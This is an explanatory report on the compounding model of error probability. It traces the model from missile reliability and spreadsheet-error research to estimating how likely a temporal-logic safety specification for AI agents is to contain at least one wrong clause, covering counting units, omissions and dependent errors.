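# From per-element error rates to the probability that a whole specification is wrong

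## What is the compounding model, and where does it come from?

The compounding model uses elementary probability to calculate the chance that something made of many parts contains at least one error, given the small chance that any one part is wrong. Engineers first used it for missiles, and computer scientists and spreadsheet researchers took it up later. Its main result, which many people find hard to believe, is that someone who gets 99 of every 100 formulas right will still make at least one error in nearly every large spreadsheet. The same arithmetic applies to safety specifications, which set out what a machine must and must not do, once they contain hundreds of requirements.

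An *element* is one unit in an error count, such as a spreadsheet formula or a line of code. An *artifact* is the finished whole, such as the spreadsheet or program. The *per-element error rate*, p, is the probability that a given element is wrong. The *artifact error probability*, P, is the probability that at least one element of the artifact is wrong.

A *formal specification* is an artifact too. It states in mathematical logic what a system must and must not do, and each requirement in it is a *clause*. A system meets the specification only if every clause holds. Since many requirements concern the order of events, they are often written in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) defines these operators over a trace, the endless sequence of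 states a system passes through. "Always a", written G a, holds if a is true in every future state. "Eventually a", written F a, holds if a is true in at least one future state. "a until b" holds if a stays true at least until b becomes true.

A survey of methods for checking AI agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), has a clause that shows the step from English to logic. In English, the agent must never access data while it is not authenticated. In temporal logic:

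G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)

The sign ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies", so the line reads "always, if the agent is not authenticated, it does not access the data". If the author swaps the two halves and writes G(¬access ⇒ ¬auth), the formula is still grammatical and a computer will accept it. But the clause is wrong, because it permits the access that the English sentence forbids and also requires an authenticated agent to access data at every moment. Other clauses depend on the order of events, like the customer-service rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) that the agent must confirm a user's identity before it starts any task.

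### Deriving the formula

Take a single clause. If it is wrong with probability p, it is right with probability 1 - p. Two clauses are both right with probability (1 - p) × (1 - p), provided that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in the other. This proviso is *independence*. Each further clause brings in another factor of 1 - p, so all n clauses are right with probability (1 - p)^n. An artifact either has no errors or has at least one, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. Hence the *compounding formula*:

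P = 1 - (1 - p)^n

Calculating the probability of at least one error is much easier if you first find the probability of no errors. Ursini and Martins (2017), in *Approximate Evaluation Method for the Probability of the Union of Independent Events*, also write out the direct method. It first adds the n separate probabilities, which gives np. That sum counts cases with two errors twice, so the method then subtracts the pairs, adds back the triples, and so on through n terms. The full series simplifies to the formula above. Stopping after the first term gives a badly wrong answer for a large specification. For 100 elements at 1%, np is 1, or certainty, while the correct probability is 63.4%. For 300 elements, np is 3, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

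The short formula also assumes *uniformity*, meaning that every element in every artifact has the same error rate. Where the rates differ, Ursini and Martins show that each element contributes its own factor, so P = 1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)…(1 - pₙ). Both formulas also require the whole to count as wrong whenever any part is wrong, so that a second mistake cannot cancel the first. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), which covers problem-solving in steps, states this condition explicitly as "no error masking" and obtains the product only for stages that err independently.

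If a specification has 300 clauses, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The probability P that at least one is wrong is therefore about 95.1%.

P is easy to confuse with the expected number of errors, np, which for this specification is 300 × 0.01 = 3. The expected number is an average over many specifications of the same kind. Out of a hundred of them, about five would contain no error, fifteen would contain exactly one, and eighteen would contain five or more. Doubling the specification to 600 clauses doubles the expected number of errors to 6 but raises P only from 95.1% to 99.8%, because P cannot exceed 100%. Once P is near that limit, np is more informative. It also doesn't require the errors to be independent, as the calculation of P does, because averages add up even when errors are linked.

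A simple approximation ties P and np together. For small p, the number 1 - p is very close to e^(-p), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…. Raising both to the power n gives

P ≈ 1 - e^(-np)

For the 300 clauses this gives 95.0%, against the exact 95.1%. The approximation is always slightly low, and the gap widens as p grows. With ten elements at 5%, it gives 39.3%, while the exact figure is 40.1%. It shows that P depends almost entirely on the product of size and error rate. Sixty clauses at 5%, 300 at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1% all have a P of about 95%. An author who cuts their error rate tenfold can therefore make a specification only about ten times as long at the same risk.

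The table gives exact values of P. Its last row has the smallest number of elements at which P passes one half.

| Elements (n) | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 33.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.5% | 63.6% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 77.8% | 95.1% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
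| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| P passes one half at | 693 | 139 | 69 | 35 | 14 |

At a 1% error rate per element, an artifact with 69 or more elements is more likely than not to contain an error. The approximation gives a rule of thumb that this threshold size is about 69 divided by the error rate in percent. The expected number of errors at that size is only about 0.7, so an artifact can be more likely wrong than right even when it averages fewer than one error.

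### From missile parts to spreadsheet cells

The formula came into engineering through a puzzle about good parts. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, products with many components often failed in the years around the Second World War even though every component was of high quality. The German V-1 missile was a bad case. The first ten all failed, either exploding on the launching pad or coming down early in the English Channel. Robert Lusser, whom the developers called in to analyse the missile, found the explanation in what engineers now call *Lusser's law*. It concerns components "in series", meaning that the system works only if every one of them works. The reliability of such a system (the probability that it does its job) is the product of the reliabilities of its components:

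R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Replacing each R with 1 - p and subtracting the result from 1 gives the compounding formula. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) instead credits the idea, in the version for n identical elements, to Eric Pieruschka and mentions Lusser only in connection with the name. The dispute matters little here because the mathematics is the ordinary multiplication rule for independent events, which neither man invented. The missile engineers' contribution was to recognize that the rule applies to a machine with hundreds of parts in series.

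Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a RAND Corporation paper given as a conference talk, applied this already familiar arithmetic to missile components that each work 99% of the time. A missile with 50 of them in series succeeds 60% of the time, and one with 300 succeeds only 5% of the time. The figures are the same for the 300-clause specification, with clauses in place of components. Carhart also worked backwards from a tolerable failure rate for the whole missile. If that rate is 5%, five major components may each fail 1% of the time, but fifty smaller ones may each fail only 0.1% of the time. For 300 clauses, the same calculation allows an error rate of about 0.017% per clause, or one wrong clause in roughly 5,850.

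Programming extended the model from hardware to text. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that if each component of a program is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with a probability of "something like" p^N. (In this report, p is instead the probability that an element is wrong.) He concluded that because N is very large, p must be "very, very close to 1", but he gave no measured value for it. He used the formula to argue that testing would never give enough confidence in each component, and that programmers should therefore structure their programs so that they can demonstrate their correctness.

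A vacuum tube works at launch and may fail by chance in flight, but a line of code or a clause is right or wrong from the moment its author writes it, and stays that way until somebody corrects it. The probability p therefore describes how often people who write such elements get them wrong, and has to be estimated by counting their mistakes.

Raymond Panko's *Hitting the Wall* (1996) reported an experiment in which business students built a small spreadsheet. Panko used it to argue for a measure that he and Richard Halverson had proposed the year before, the *cell error rate*, which is the percentage of cells that contain errors. Most earlier studies had given only the percentage of spreadsheets with any errors, which does not show how many errors there were or account for the size of the spreadsheet. Programmers already had a better measure, the error rate per statement, which they could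 multiply by a program's length to estimate roughly how many errors it contained.

Panko gave the probability of at least one error in a spreadsheet calculation as P = 1 - (1 - CER)^N. Here CER stands for the cell error rate. N counts the cells in a "cascade", his term for a chain of cells that feed one another down to a bottom-line value such as a total cost. For the formula, he cited Lorge and Solomon (1955), a psychology paper on how groups solve problems, rather than the missile engineers. He also saw that for large models, the question becomes how many errors there are rather than whether there are any. With error rates of 1% to 5%, a model of 1,000 cells should contain between 10 and 50 errors.

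The argument has stayed much the same since. Twenty years later, Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, plotted P for cascades of 25 and 100 cells and called the probability of an error "overwhelming" at cell error rates of 1% to 5%. That is fair for 100 cells at 5%, where P is 99.4%, but too strong at 1%, where P is 63.4% for 100 cells and 22.2% for 25.

### How the formula gets misstated

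People are poor at doing this calculation in their heads. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, remarks that many people think a spreadsheet with a 5% error rate per formula has only a 15% or 20% chance of containing an error. He gives no source, so the remark is better taken as a teacher's experience than as a finding. Under the compounding model, 15% to 20% is about right for a spreadsheet with three or four formulas, but an error is nearly certain in one with 100.

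Panko made the opposite mistake in 1996. Directly below his formula, he writes that with a cell error rate of even 1% "in a cascade of only ten or twenty cells", the probability of an error in the model "will be very close to 100%". The formula gives 9.6% for ten cells and 18.2% for twenty. Reaching 95% would take 299 cells at that error rate, or an error rate of about 26% in a cascade of ten cells. A model with thirty separate ten-cell cascades would also bring P to 95% at the 1% rate, but Panko introduces longer and more numerous cascades only afterwards, as things that make matters worse. His sentence is wrong, and anyone who quotes it without the formula will overstate the risk in a small spreadsheet by a factor of five to ten.

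Panko made a different slip in 2008. He defined C as the error rate per formula and N as the number of formulas in the spreadsheet, not counting copies, and then gave the probability of an error in the whole spreadsheet as approximately C^N. With C at 5% and N at 10, that is about one in ten trillion, and it shrinks as the spreadsheet grows. Under these definitions, C^N is the chance that every formula is wrong. The same calculation would be right for redundant parts. Carhart used it for a missile with two guidance systems, each of which fails a quarter of the time. The missile is lost only if both fail, and the chance of that is 1/4 × 1/4, or one in sixteen.

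The confusion comes from a nearby table, where Panko correctly uses C^N for accuracy. If C is the probability that one formula is right, C^N is the probability that all N are right, and 1 - C^N is the probability of at least one error. His computed values correctly use 1 - C^N. For ten formulas, he gives 40.1% at an error rate of 5% and 18.3% at 2%, the same as in the table above.

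## What counts as an element, and what counts as an error?

The compounding formula takes two numbers, n and p, and both depend on what we count. Bradley and McDaid (2009), in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, show a corner of a spreadsheet with twelve filled cells. Nine hold typed-in numbers, and three hold the same formula, written once and then copied. So n is 12 if the unit is a filled cell, 3 if it is a formula cell, and 1 if it is a *unique formula*, meaning a formula written once, however many cells it is then copied into. Bradley and McDaid use that term more narrowly, starting a new unique formula wherever a gap interrupts the copies, and they get 2. At an error rate of 1% per unit, P for the same twelve cells is 11.4%, 3.0%, 1.0% or 2.0%, respectively.

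The counts are much further apart in working spreadsheets. Pryor's *Correctness is not enough* (2008) lists six spreadsheets from recent reviews and calculates P for each, assuming that 1% of unique formulas are wrong. The last column below adds the expected number of errors if 1% is instead the rate per formula cell.

| Spreadsheet | Formula cells | Unique formulas | P at 1% per unique formula | Expected errors at 1% per formula cell |
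|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS1 | 67,013 | 351 | 97% | 670 |
| SS2 | 10,587 | 37 | 31% | 106 |
| SS3 | 144,378 | 284 | 94% | 1,444 |
| SS4 | 30,252 | 209 | 88% | 303 |
| SS5 | 20,938 | 260 | 93% | 209 |
| SS6 | 3,245 | 164 | 81% | 32 |

With formula cells as the unit, P is practically 100% for all six spreadsheets. Even SS6, the smallest, would have less than one chance in a hundred trillion of being free of errors. The choice of unit also changes which spreadsheet looks riskier, because SS2 has three times as many formula cells as SS6 but less than a quarter as many unique formulas. SS2's 31% is probably too low, because it does most of its calculating in macros (small programs attached to the spreadsheet), and neither count includes their code.

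Pryor complains that published cell error rates often don't say whether they are percentages of all cells, formula cells or unique formulas. The choice can change the rate greatly. In *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context*, Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir (2008) audited three large workbooks at an international company. They counted errors both by wrong cell and by "error class", which is a wrong formula together with its copies, and found 1,832 wrong cells but only 109 error classes. One workbook, used to analyse the cost of materials, had 14 wrong cells in 5 error classes. Its error rate was 0.08% of filled cells, 0.2% of formula cells or 5.3% of unique formulas.

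All three rates are correct, but each is valid only with the n used to calculate it. Applying the rate per formula cell, 0.2%, to the workbook's 95 unique formulas gives a P of 17%, although the auditors had found five separate mistakes in the workbook. Applying the 5.3% rate to the 7,174 formula cells predicts nearly 380 wrong cells, when there were 14.

A matching pair is necessary but not sufficient, because the probability formula also assumes independence. If a spreadsheet formula is wrong, all its copies are wrong too, so Bradley and McDaid count unique formulas. The best unit is one where each mistake produces one wrong element. Unique formulas come close, though copying can itself introduce errors. In the audit by Clermont and colleagues, 1,222 of the 1,832 wrong cells held a typed-in number where a formula belonged, and another 215 came from copying a formula too far. Both can happen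 when the original formula is right.

### The same calculation in five cells or nine

Counting unique formulas doesn't help when the formulas differ in difficulty. Bregar (2008), in *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models*, gives two spreadsheets that both score an option on attributes such as CPU and RAM, weight the scores and add them up. One uses nine cells with simple formulas. The other uses five, but one of them, labelled "Utility", contains six cell references and operations nested three levels deep. At a fixed rate of 1% per cell, P is 8.6% for the nine-cell version and 4.9% for the five-cell version, so packing several easy formulas into one hard one seems to nearly halve the risk.

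Bregar concludes that each cell needs its own error rate, adjusted for its complexity, and proposes ways to measure complexity. Some are simple counts, such as the number of operators in a formula and the depth of nesting. Another, the *dispersion of references*, measures how far a formula is from the cells it refers to. It equals 1 - e^(-0.01Δ), where Δ is the sum, over all references, of the distance in columns times the distance in rows. A single reference to a cell five columns and four rows away gives Δ = 20 and a dispersion of 0.18. A reference within the same row or column adds nothing, because earlier research had found that slips are more common when a formula refers to cells in both a different row and a different column. Bregar had not validated these measures in practice, so they can be used to identify suspect formulas but not to decide how much to raise p.

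### Converting between units

Probability theory does give a condition that any adjustment must meet. Suppose that an element has m parts, each wrong with probability a, and that the parts err independently. The compounding formula then applies to the element itself, and its error rate is

p = 1 - (1 - a)^m

An artifact with n such elements has mn parts. The probability that all the parts are right is (1 - a)^(mn), which equals (1 - p)^n. P is therefore the same whether we count elements or parts, as long as we adjust the error rate to match. In Bregar's example, the "Utility" cell replaces five of the nine simple cells. If each of those five is wrong 1% of the time, the error rate for "Utility" should be 1 - 0.99^5, or 4.9%. The two spreadsheets are then equally likely to contain an error.

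The same problem arises with clauses, because their boundaries are partly a matter of style. In temporal logic, an author can join two "always" clauses, G a and G b, into the single clause G(a ∧ b), where ∧ means "and", without changing what they require. An author could even join all 300 clauses of the example specification into one formula. A clause can also be split into smaller parts. For example, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which forbids data access without authentication, has six parts: the "always", the "implies", two "nots" and two conditions. If each part is wrong 0.2% of the time, the clause is wrong about 1.2% of the time.

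The next table describes the 300-clause specification in four units. The third column shows the error rate that matches each unit, and the last shows the result of wrongly keeping the rate at 1% for every unit.

| Unit | n | Matching rate | P at the matching rate | P if the rate stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole specification as one formula | 1 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 1.0% |
| Clauses joined in pairs | 150 | 1.99% | 95.1% | 77.9% |
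| Single clause | 300 | 1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Part of a clause (six in each) | 1,800 | 0.17% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |

Anyone who reuses an error rate measured on logic formulas therefore needs to know how long those formulas were. If each part has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, a clause with twelve parts is wrong about 2.4% of the time, about twice as often as a clause with six.

Published figures for spreadsheets roughly fit the conversion. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko puts the error rate at 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions, such as typing or pointing to a cell, and at 2% to 5% for whole formulas. The conversion gives those formula rates if a formula takes about ten actions, which is plausible. But the agreement is partly luck, because many formula errors are mistakes of reasoning that can't be traced to a single action. Splitting a clause into symbols has the same problem. An author who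 swaps "auth" and "access" gets two symbols wrong through one mistake, but the conversion treats them as two independent errors.

### Which faults count

An error is a departure from some standard, and often nobody has written the standard down. Pryor could not easily check the predictions for the six spreadsheets, because most spreadsheets have no adequate description of what they should calculate. In one review, a key question was whether a spreadsheet handled capital allowances (a tax deduction for investment) correctly, but nobody was prepared to say what correct handling would be. A clause in a specification has the same problem, because its standard is an English requirement or an intention in somebody's head. If the English is ambiguous, two reviewers can disagree about whether the clause is wrong.

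Even with a clear standard, researchers disagree about which faults to include. Most separate *quantitative errors*, which make a value wrong now, from *qualitative errors*, which make a wrong value likely later. Typing a tax rate directly into a formula is a qualitative error, since the result stays correct until the rate changes. Only 241 of the 1,832 wrong cells that Clermont and colleagues found were quantitative errors, and the materials workbook had none. That workbook's error rate is 0.08%, 0.2% or 5.3% depending on the unit, but zero if only quantitative errors count. Bradley and McDaid describe a larger audit of 50 spreadsheets, where the rate was 1.79% of formula cells with poor practice included and 0.87% for wrong results alone. *The Wall and The Ball* (2008) adds a second, broader cell error rate that includes headings and titles, because these too can affect a decision.

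Averages over several studies can hide all these differences. Panko's widely quoted average cell error rate for spreadsheets in real use is 5.2%. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, traced it to five sources covering 43 spreadsheets. Thirty of the 43 came from a single source, in which auditors had raised "issues" about 6.9% of unique formulas. The source did not define an issue, and the auditors were looking at first versions, which then went through an average of six revisions. Another source counted errors per formula cell, while the audit by Clermont and colleagues contributed a percentage of filled cells. The 5.2% thus has no single unit or definition of error, so no number of elements n corresponds to it.

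### Before or after the author's corrections

People correct many of their own mistakes as they work, and later inspection removes more, so p also depends on when the errors are counted. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, estimates that about 10% of formulas are wrong when people first enter them, and half that or less by the time they consider the spreadsheet finished.

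Published rates were measured at different points in this process. Powell and colleagues report that three experiments which counted errors as they were entered found rates of 11.3% to 21%. Those rates include typing slips that people fixed at once. Experiments that counted errors in finished spreadsheets found 2% to 17%. The 1.7% from Panko's 1996 experiment is also a rate for finished work. Pryor quotes a laboratory range of 1.1% to 21%, but the upper end is an entry rate, so it is weak evidence about finished spreadsheets.

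For a specification, the useful p is the error rate after the author's own corrections and before anyone else's review. The 1% in the running example is such a rate. Using an entry rate of 10% instead would raise the expected number of wrong clauses from 3 to 30, though the author would fix many of them before anyone else saw them. A rate measured after inspection leads to an underestimate if the analyst then subtracts the errors that an inspection should find, because this counts the effect of inspection twice.

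### Clauses that nobody wrote

Self-correction works badly for omissions. Panko describes a 1984 study by Carl Martin Allwood of students solving mathematical problems. Skipped steps were 9% of the errors the students made, but they noticed none of them unprompted, so skipped steps were 29% of the errors that remained.

The compounding formula accounts for only some omissions. A clause that lacks a necessary condition is wrong, so it counts towards the error rate p. A clause that is missing altogether is not among the n elements, so it does not affect the result. For example, a specification might forbid an unauthenticated agent to read data but not to delete it, because nobody thought of deletion. Every clause may be correct, and the specification still permits the deletion. Bradley and McDaid acknowledge that their model leaves out omissions.

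The remedy is a separate term. Let q be the probability that at least one necessary clause is missing from a specification whose written clauses are all correct. The specification is right only if all its clauses are right and nothing is missing, so

P = 1 - (1 - p)^n × (1 - q)

An early experiment gives some idea of how large q can be. Polly Brown and John Gould asked people to build spreadsheets from written descriptions. Panko reports that 44% of the spreadsheets had errors if omissions did not count and 63% if they did. So 56% were correct in what they contained, and 19% of all the spreadsheets had omissions but no other errors. Dividing 19 by 56 gives a q of about 34%, though a figure from spreadsheets only illustrates what q might be for specifications.

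In the running example, a q of 34% raises P only from 95.1% to 96.8%, because P is already close to 100%. The same q matters much more when the error rate per clause is low. With 300 clauses and an error rate of 0.017% per clause, it raises P from 5% to 37%. Further work on the existing clauses could never bring P below 34%.

Omissions can be counted in p if there is a complete list of what the artifact should contain. Panko had such a list in 1996, a model solution with 25 cells. He divided the students' 30 errors, more than half of them omissions, by the 1,800 cells in 72 copies of the model solution, which gave a rate of 1.7%. Counting the students' actual cells would have given a higher rate, because their spreadsheets were generally smaller. The 1.7% already includes omissions, so anyone who uses it for p and then adds q counts them twice. People writing a specification could use a numbered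 list of English requirements in the same way, with n as the number of requirements and a missing clause as one wrong element. Then q would cover only the requirements that nobody put on the list.

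## What happens when errors within one artifact are not independent?

The compounding formula requires errors to be independent, which is a strong assumption. When one author makes many errors in one document, the errors often have a common cause. So a reviewer who had found the first twenty clauses wrong would hardly believe that the twenty-first still had only a 1% chance of being wrong.

A misunderstood operator can cause errors in several clauses at once. Suppose the author believes that "a until b" forces a to become false once b is true, when it only requires a to hold until then. Every clause that relies on this belief will be wrong. A faulty shared definition has the same effect. If the symbol "auth" is true for anyone who has ever logged in, when it should be true only for someone who is logged in now, then G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access) is wrong, as is every other clause that relies on "auth".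 Copying a wrong formula or clause repeats the error in every copy. Stress and fatigue link errors more weakly, by raising the error rate for everything the author writes while stressed or tired. Panko cites an estimate that moderately high stress makes experienced people five times as error-prone in work that calls for diagnosis and decisions.

Nuclear plant analysts have studied this problem closely because they need to know how likely an operator is to make several mistakes in a row. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives the example of a person who fills in a tax return, then fills it in again a day later without looking at the first version. The arithmetic slips in the two versions are practically independent, but if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the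 same way twice. The formula's assumption of independence therefore fits slips much better than misunderstandings.

Another of their examples shows how much a common cause can matter. A technician sets up test equipment once and uses it to calibrate three instruments. The setup is wrong 1% of the time, and a wrong setup spoils all three calibrations unless the technician becomes suspicious when the second instrument also seems to need adjusting. Swain and Guttmann judge that the technician becomes suspicious nine times in ten, so the chance that all three calibrations are wrong is one in a thousand. If the three errors were independent, each with a probability of 1%, the chance would be one in a million.

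### Limits that hold for any kind of dependence

If two clauses are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is their sum, 2%, minus the chance that both are wrong. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives the bounds on this overlap. It can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, and it can be zero unless they add up to more than 1. Here the overlap lies between 0 and 1%, so the chance of at least one error lies between 1% and 2%. If the errors are independent, they overlap 0.01% of the time and the chance is 1.99%, almost at the top of the range.

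The same reasoning works for any number of elements:

largest single rate ≤ P ≤ the smaller of 1 and the sum of the rates

The lower limit holds because the artifact is wrong at least as often as its most error-prone element. The upper limit holds because adding up the rates counts every wrong artifact at least once, and counts those with several errors more than once.

If each of 300 clauses has a 1% chance of being wrong, then P, the probability that a specification contains at least one wrong clause, can be as low as 1% or as high as 100%. In a set of 100 specifications, P is 1% if one specification has all 300 clauses wrong and the other 99 are perfect. P is 100% if every specification has exactly three wrong clauses and no clause is wrong in more than one specification. In both cases, each clause is wrong in one specification out of 100. The error rate per clause therefore barely constrains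 P unless we also know how errors occur together.

### Why shared causes lower P

If an error in one clause makes an error in the other more likely, both are wrong more than 0.01% of the time. P is the sum of the two error rates, 2%, minus this overlap, so a larger overlap means a smaller P. The compounding formula therefore gives an upper limit on P for two such clauses.

Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, extended this result to any number of parts. They developed the general theory in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). To apply their definition to a specification, give each clause a 1 if it is wrong and a 0 if it is right. Then choose any two scores that depend on these numbers and never fall when another clause goes wrong. One might be the number of errors in the first half of the specification,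 and the other might be 1 or 0 according to whether clause 200 is wrong. The errors are *associated* if every such pair of scores has a covariance of zero or more, which means that the two scores never tend to move in opposite directions. For associated errors, Esary and colleagues proved that

P ≤ 1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)…(1 - pₙ)

The proof adds one clause at a time. If the errors are associated, the events "all clauses so far are correct" and "the next clause is correct" are either positively correlated or uncorrelated, so the probability that both hold is at least the product of their separate probabilities. Repeating this step through the last clause shows that the probability of a perfect specification is at least the product of all the (1 - p) factors. In the running example, that probability is at least 4.9%, so P is at most 95.1%.

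With three or more clauses, the formula can be wrong even when errors in every pair of clauses are independent. Suppose that three clauses are each wrong half the time, and that only four outcomes are possible, all equally likely: the first clause alone is wrong, the second alone, the third alone, or all three. Errors in any two clauses are independent, since both are wrong a quarter of the time. But at least one clause is wrong in every outcome, so P is 100%, while the formula gives 87.5%.

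Two other results from Esary and colleagues make association easy to recognize. Independent variables are associated, and so are any quantities that depend on associated variables and never fall when those variables rise. Errors in clauses are therefore associated if their causes are independent of one another and can only make clauses wrong, whether each cause affects one clause or several. Slips, faulty definitions and misunderstood operators mostly fit this description.

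An author who notices a mistake may take more care afterwards, which makes further errors less likely. Swain and Guttmann call this negative dependence and leave it out of their model because they consider it rare in nuclear plants. It can push P, the probability that the specification contains an error, above the value given by the formula that assumes independence. This hardly matters for 300 clauses, where P can rise only from 95.1% to 100%. It can matter more for 100 clauses, where the formula gives 63.4%.

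Dependence between errors helps here only because a specification needs every clause to be right. Swain and Guttmann give an example of three tasks with error rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Raising the dependence from low to high slightly lowers the chance of at least one failure, from about 6% to 5.5%, but raises the chance that all three fail from about 0.015% to 1.3%. Shared mistakes are therefore dangerous where tasks back one another up, as when two reviewers check the same clause and miss the same errors.

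### Errors that come in blocks

The simplest model of a shared cause divides the 300 clauses into 30 groups of ten, where each group might depend on one definition. The ten clauses in a group are right or wrong together, and each group is wrong 1% of the time. Each clause is then still wrong 1% of the time, but there are only 30 independent chances of a mistake:

P = 1 - 0.99^30 = 26.0%

The expected number of wrong clauses is still 3. In a hundred specifications of this kind, about 74 would be perfect, 22 would have ten wrong clauses, and four would have twenty or more. Under independence, only about five in a hundred would be perfect, but the rest would average just over three wrong clauses each.

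The following table varies the size of the blocks. Its last column is the expected number of errors, 3, divided by P.

| Clauses per block | Blocks | P | Average number of errors in a specification that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 300 | 95.1% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 150 | 77.9% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 60 | 45.3% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 30 | 26.0% | 11.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 9.6% | 31.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 101 |
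| 300 | 1 | 1.0% | 300 |

P multiplied by the last column always equals 3, so one can fall only if the other rises. A shared misunderstanding concentrates the same number of wrong clauses in fewer specifications. This is better if a single wrong clause makes a specification worthless, because more specifications are then free of errors. If the damage is proportional to the number of wrong clauses, the average damage is the same in every row, though repairs may be easier because correcting one definition can fix ten clauses.

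The 77.9% figure is correct for blocks of two, though not for clauses joined in pairs, because the two clauses in a block share a single 1% chance of error.

Audits of spreadsheets show that errors come in groups. Bradley and McDaid describe an audit of 50 spreadsheets in which Powell and colleagues counted both wrong cells and "instances", meaning separate occurrences of an error. An instance covered 10.05 cells on average. Their error rate of 1.79%, which includes poor practice, means about 4,850 faulty cells among 270,722 formula cells, or roughly 480 instances. The average spreadsheet thus had nearly a hundred faulty cells but fewer than ten instances. Clermont and colleagues found a similar ratio in their audit, about 17 wrong cells per error class, although it was under three in their materials workbook.

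For a specification, ten is only an illustration, because copying a formula across a row takes a second and people seldom write clauses that way. But the calculation is easy to redo with another figure. Let M be the expected number of separate mistakes, which is np divided by the average number of clauses that one mistake spoils. If the mistakes are independent of one another and each is unlikely, then

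P ≈ 1 - e^(-M)

With three expected wrong clauses and ten clauses per mistake, M is 0.3 and P is about 26%.

Real specifications would also contain individual slips, and a moderate number of these is enough to keep P high. Suppose that half of each clause's 1% error rate comes from a cause shared by its group of ten, and half from slips in that clause alone. P is then 81%, much closer to the 95% for independent errors than to the 26% for pure blocks. This is because the expected number of slips across the 300 clauses is 1.5, while the expected number of shared errors across the 30 groups is only 0.15. Shared causes therefore lower P substantially only if they account for nearly all the errors.

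### Errors that depend on the clause before

Dependence can also pass from each clause to the next, as when an author loses concentration for a few minutes. Swain and Guttmann's handbook has equations for this case. They define five levels of dependence between one task and the next, from zero to complete. Let r be the probability that a person does a task correctly when nothing else influences it. If the person has just done the previous task correctly, the probability becomes:

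- low dependence: (1 + 19r)/20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6r)/7
- high dependence: (1 + r)/2

If r is the success rate for a single element, the chance of a success straight after a success is r with zero dependence and 1 with complete dependence. The three middle levels lie about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from r to 1. The same equations give the chance of an error straight after an error if r is replaced by the error rate.

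For clauses with a 1% error rate, the probability r that a clause is right is 0.99. High dependence raises it to 0.995 after a correct clause. The first clause has nothing before it, so the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99 × 0.995^299, or 22.1%, and the chance P that at least one is wrong is 77.9%. The same calculation applies to the other levels of dependence.

| Dependence on the previous clause | Chance of an error straight after an error | Average run of wrong clauses | P |
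|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 1.0 | 95.1% |
| Low | 6.0% | 1.1 | 94.3% |
| Moderate | 15.1% | 1.2 | 92.5% |
| High | 50.5% | 2.0 | 77.9% |
| Complete | 100% | 300 | 1.0% |

Even "high" dependence, which makes an error about fifty times as likely after another error, lowers P no further than blocks of two do. The clause after a wrong one is still right about half the time, so runs of errors average only two clauses, as the column of average runs shows. For runs to average ten clauses, an error would have to follow an error 90% of the time, and P would then be about 27%, close to the figure for blocks of ten. P therefore depends mainly on how many clauses one mistake affects. A lapse of concentration affects a few neighbouring clauses, but a misunderstood operator or a faulty definition can affect every clause that uses it, however far apart, so widely shared causes matter far more to P.

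Swain and Guttmann chose these equations because they gave believable answers for nuclear plants, and they described the values as interim. An earlier scheme they tried put high dependence three-quarters of the way to complete, which would make P for the 300 clauses 53% instead of 78%. They put no level between high and complete because it would make little difference to the chance that several tasks all fail. But the gap matters for a long specification, because P falls from 78% at high dependence to 1% at complete dependence. They also assumed that only the immediately preceding task has any influence, and acknowledged that this is not entirely valid. A misunderstanding violates the assumption, because it can leave fifty clauses unaffected and then cause an error in the next one that uses the same operator.

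Herberger and Boring object that the equations can contradict the laws of probability. If one event has a probability of 70% and the next 4%, the second can follow the first at most 5.7% of the time, but the handbook's "complete" dependence requires it to follow every time. They show that the contradiction disappears when the two probabilities are equal. All 300 clauses in the running example have the same error rate, so the objection does not affect the table.

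### Estimating the error rate from a few examples

Shared causes also make the error rate harder to measure. Suppose an analyst checks five specifications, 1,500 clauses in all, with perfect accuracy. If each clause has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the analyst will find about 15 errors, and the chance of finding none is negligible. If errors occur at the same average rate but in blocks of ten, there is a 22% chance that all five specifications are error-free, and the analyst may conclude that the error rate is close to zero. Another analyst checking five other specifications could find 30 wrong clauses and estimate the rate at 2%.

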